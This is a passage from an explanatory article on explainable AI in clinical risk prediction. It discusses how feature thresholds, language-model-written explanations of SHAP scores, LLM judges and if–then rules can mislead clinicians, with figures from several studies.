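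Program code assigns the status in step 3, so the language model cannot pick a different cutoff for each patient, but it can still get the facts wrong. A smaller model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, when the record showed neither. The larger model was more reliable, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that explanations still included outside information despite explicit rules against it.

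### Where "elevated" begins

In the threshold table, BUN counts as elevated at 43 mg/dL or above. The table below compares some of the thresholds with the average values in the data.

| Feature | Threshold | Average patient |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest BUN (mg/dL) | 43 or more | 36.5 |
| Lowest oxygen saturation (%) | 91 or less | 90.1 |
| Average heart rate (beats per minute) | 130 or more | 85.9 |
| Average systolic pressure (mmHg) | 90 or less | 114.3 |
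| Shortest clotting time, PTT (seconds) | More than 37 | 37.5 |

These thresholds were designed for different purposes. The BUN threshold of 43 comes from a study that used decision trees to sort heart-failure patients by their risk of death. Laboratories usually consider BUN high from about 20, so a patient at 40 has an abnormal result that the software does not label "elevated". The oxygen threshold comes from an early warning score, which applies it to a single reading. The software applies it to the lowest reading of the day, and the average patient falls below it, so the label "low oxygen" does little to distinguish this patient from the others.

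The heart-rate threshold, by contrast, is too high. If patients' average heart rates follow a bell curve, only about 4 in 1,000 patients average 130 beats per minute or more. A patient who averages 115 over a day has an abnormally fast heartbeat by the usual definition, but not by this table.

Urine output needs a conversion as well as a threshold. The table defines low output as less than 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour for at least six hours, but the feature is a total. Over 24 hours, the limit is 720 millilitres for a patient who weighs 60 kg and 1,200 millilitres for one who weighs 100 kg, so a total of 1,000 millilitres is low only for the heavier patient. Weight is not one of the 18 features, so the code would have to get it from elsewhere or assume a value.

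### A language model as judge

Chandrasekaran and colleagues had a second language model, gpt-oss with 20 billion parameters, rate the explanations. They compared the paragraphs with a plain text version of the SHAP scores.

| Measure | SHAP as text | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model's inputs and scores | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Medically plausible | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Useful for decisions | 0.502 | 0.823 |
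| Helps the reader make sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The paragraphs scored much higher on usefulness and sense-making but about the same on faithfulness. The researchers call these measures "human-aligned", but no clinician rated anything, and they plan a study with clinicians next. The ratings are averages over 30 runs on the same patient data, so they show how much the ratings vary between runs but not whether the paragraphs would do as well for other patients.

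The comparison also varies content and format together. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) found, in experiments with the public and with medical students, that format was often the critical factor. A fluent paragraph might therefore have done better than a list of scores even if both contained the same information.

By a separate measure, the features mentioned in the paragraphs account for an average of 94% of the total size of the SHAP scores, but this calculation leaves out the embeddings. If the embeddings made up 30% of the total (an invented figure), the paragraphs would cover only about 66% of what moved the prediction. Most of the missing part would come from the embeddings, which the researchers added to improve accuracy.

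### Explanations written without the SHAP scores

NEURON gives its language model the SHAP scores. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead gave a language model only the patient's data and the predicted risk, then checked whether its explanation matched the SHAP scores. Their data cover 2,353 intensive-care stays, 191 of which ended in death. Their XGBoost prediction model had an AUROC of 0.855.

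They generated explanations for 38 patients in two ways. The *standalone* version used a single prompt, while the *agentic pipeline* used four prompts in a fixed order to interpret the data, apply guidelines, consider possible causes and write the explanation. Both used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, a very small model. SHAP scores for comparison were available for only 14 of the patients.

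| Measure | Standalone | Agentic pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the top three SHAP features | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Direction matches the predicted risk | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Refers to clinical guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Gives specific patient values | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| Plausible | 0.671 | 0.700 |

The overlap is the number of features that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of three that share one feature score 1/5, or 0.2, so on average the explanations shared less than one feature with the SHAP list. Picking three features at random from 17, roughly the number of measurements in the study, would give an average overlap of about 0.11. The confidence intervals for both methods include 0.11 (0.075–0.279 and 0.018–0.143), so neither was clearly better than picking at random.

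The explanations were nevertheless fairly plausible, because a language model can give medical reasons why a patient might die whether or not XGBoost's prediction was based on them. The pipeline referred to guidelines far more often, but its reasons were no closer to what XGBoost's predictions were based on. The other differences are too small to interpret. For example, 92.9% and 78.6% are 13 and 11 patients out of 14.

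Zhu and colleagues also looked for "outcome leakage", meaning explanations that reveal whether the patient died. They searched for words such as "survival" and flagged one standalone explanation and none from the pipeline. Neither method had access to the outcome, so the flagged explanation may only have discussed the patient's chances of survival.

Missing data were a more serious problem. Lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen, was among the five most influential features, but 81.5% of the test records had no value for it. Mean arterial pressure was missing from 84.7%. Zhu and colleagues warn that a language model may sound more certain than such data justify.

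Software can catch some of these errors if the language model receives the SHAP scores. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text and compares them with the SHAP table. If it finds a mismatch, it sends the text back for correction. If the text says "high" instead of giving a number, the checker may record no value and so have less to compare.

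When a language model makes the prediction itself, there may be no separate SHAP table to check its explanation against. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested language models on 150 questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam and found that the models' reasons for correct answers were often less faithful than their reasons for incorrect ones. A doctor therefore cannot infer from a correct answer that the stated reasons produced it.

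### Four physicians and an if–then rule

Rules are another way to put a model's output into clinical terms. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) showed four physicians and four nurses at a German university hospital mock-ups of a program that recommends ventilator settings. One explanation in the mock-ups was a simple if–then rule that approximated how the program reached its recommendation.

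Three of the physicians found the rule easy to understand and the fourth gave no answer, but all four considered it unsuitable for clinical work and wanted it removed. They thought it made the program look simpler than it was, and that less experienced staff might learn wrong or clinically untested rules from it. One physician wrote, "False security." A warning that the rule was only an approximation would take up more of the user's attention.

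Their objection differs from Kovalerchuk's complaint about quasi-explanations, because the rule contained no terms foreign to the domain but was not the model itself. By contrast, the rules for calcifications that Ruiz judged were the ones that made the diagnoses.

The researchers did not show the rule to the nurses because of the physicians' reaction, so the unanimous verdict comes from four people. If only half of all physicians objected to such rules, four chosen at random would all object about once in 16 times. These four were anaesthesiology residents from a research group involved in the project, not a random sample, and they discussed the rule together before rating it. A group this small can reveal a problem and the reasons behind it, which is the purpose of an early usability test, but it cannot show how common the objection is.

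Larger studies have found more mixed results. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart specialists three explanations of one prediction: SHAP scores, a rule, and examples of how different test results would change the risk. Twelve ranked SHAP first, two ranked the rule first, and ten ranked the rule last. Their main complaint was that they learned nothing new from a rule with only two laboratory values. Some valued its cutoffs as a quick prompt to look more closely, while others were unsure where the cutoffs came from.

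Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) tested a small decision tree, which can be written as if–then rules, on ten Italian clinicians in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* These clinicians too preferred SHAP, but the researchers considered the tree promising. Its prediction matched the model's in 48 of 50 cases. In the other two, the tree would have given a doctor reasons for a prediction the model had not made.

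Clinicians' opinions of an explanation also do not reliably predict its effects. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP reports written with a language model increased their trust. But *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the recommendation was unsafe, and that their ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not match how long they looked at them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found no correlation between doctors' ratings of explanations and whether they followed the program's suggestions.

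### When risk rises at 118 and "high" begins at 140

Wording that is closer to a clinician's terms can hide how the model works. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks from systolic pressure alone. Its estimate is 8% below 118 mmHg, jumps to 14% at 118 and then rises by 0.05 percentage points per mmHg. The average prediction is 12%. The software that writes the explanation calls a pressure "high" only if it is above 140. (All the figures are invented.)

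| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Predicted risk | SHAP score (percentage points) | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 8.0% | −4.0 | Not high |
| 120 | 14.1% | +2.1 | Not high |
| 138 | 15.0% | +3.0 | Not high |
| 142 | 15.2% | +3.2 | High |

The patients at 116 and 120 get the same description, although their predicted risks differ by 6.1 points. Those at 138 and 142, whose risks differ by 0.2 points, get different descriptions. A doctor who read only the wording would assume that the predicted risk rises at about 140.

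For the patient at 120, the language model would receive two statements, that his blood pressure is not high and that it raises his risk. It could repeat both, which would look like a mistake. It could leave out blood pressure and emphasise something else, or write "elevated blood pressure", which would contradict the threshold table. It would be more useful to explain that the risk model's prediction jumps at 118, but NEURON's prompt forbids mentioning "internal mechanics". A doctor who knew about the jump might suspect a fault in the data or an effect of treatment, as with the steps in the intensive-care curves.

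BUN may be a real example. In the oldest Boston data, Lengerich and colleagues found a sharp rise in risk that ended at 35 mg/dL. If BUN is called "elevated" only from 43, the word first appears after that rise has ended. NEURON's models were trained on newer data and may have learned a different curve, but the explanations would not show it to a doctor.

Some clinicians would not miss this information. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, reports that participants in two studies wanted to understand the output, not the model. A doctor who has to decide quickly may reasonably care more about whether the patient's kidneys are failing than about where a curve bends. Leaving the information out works if someone else has already checked the model and the text the doctor reads does not claim to give the model's reasons.

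A familiar explanation may make a wrong prediction easier to accept. According to *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted a program's advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP scores or no explanation. Greater acceptance helps only when the advice is good. In Bergomi and colleagues' study, clinicians accepted the model's predictions 86% of the time on average, although the predictions were wrong in half of the cases, judged by whether the hospital had actually admitted the patient.

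An explanation can include both the clinical term and the number. In the study by Haas and colleagues, one heart-failure nurse asked for normal ranges on the SHAP chart, which would let a reader compare the measurement, the usual limit and the effect on the prediction. A sentence could do the same: "Systolic pressure is 120, which is not high, but this model's risk estimate jumps at 118." Software can find the 118 by changing the pressure entered for the patient in small steps and rerunning the model each time.
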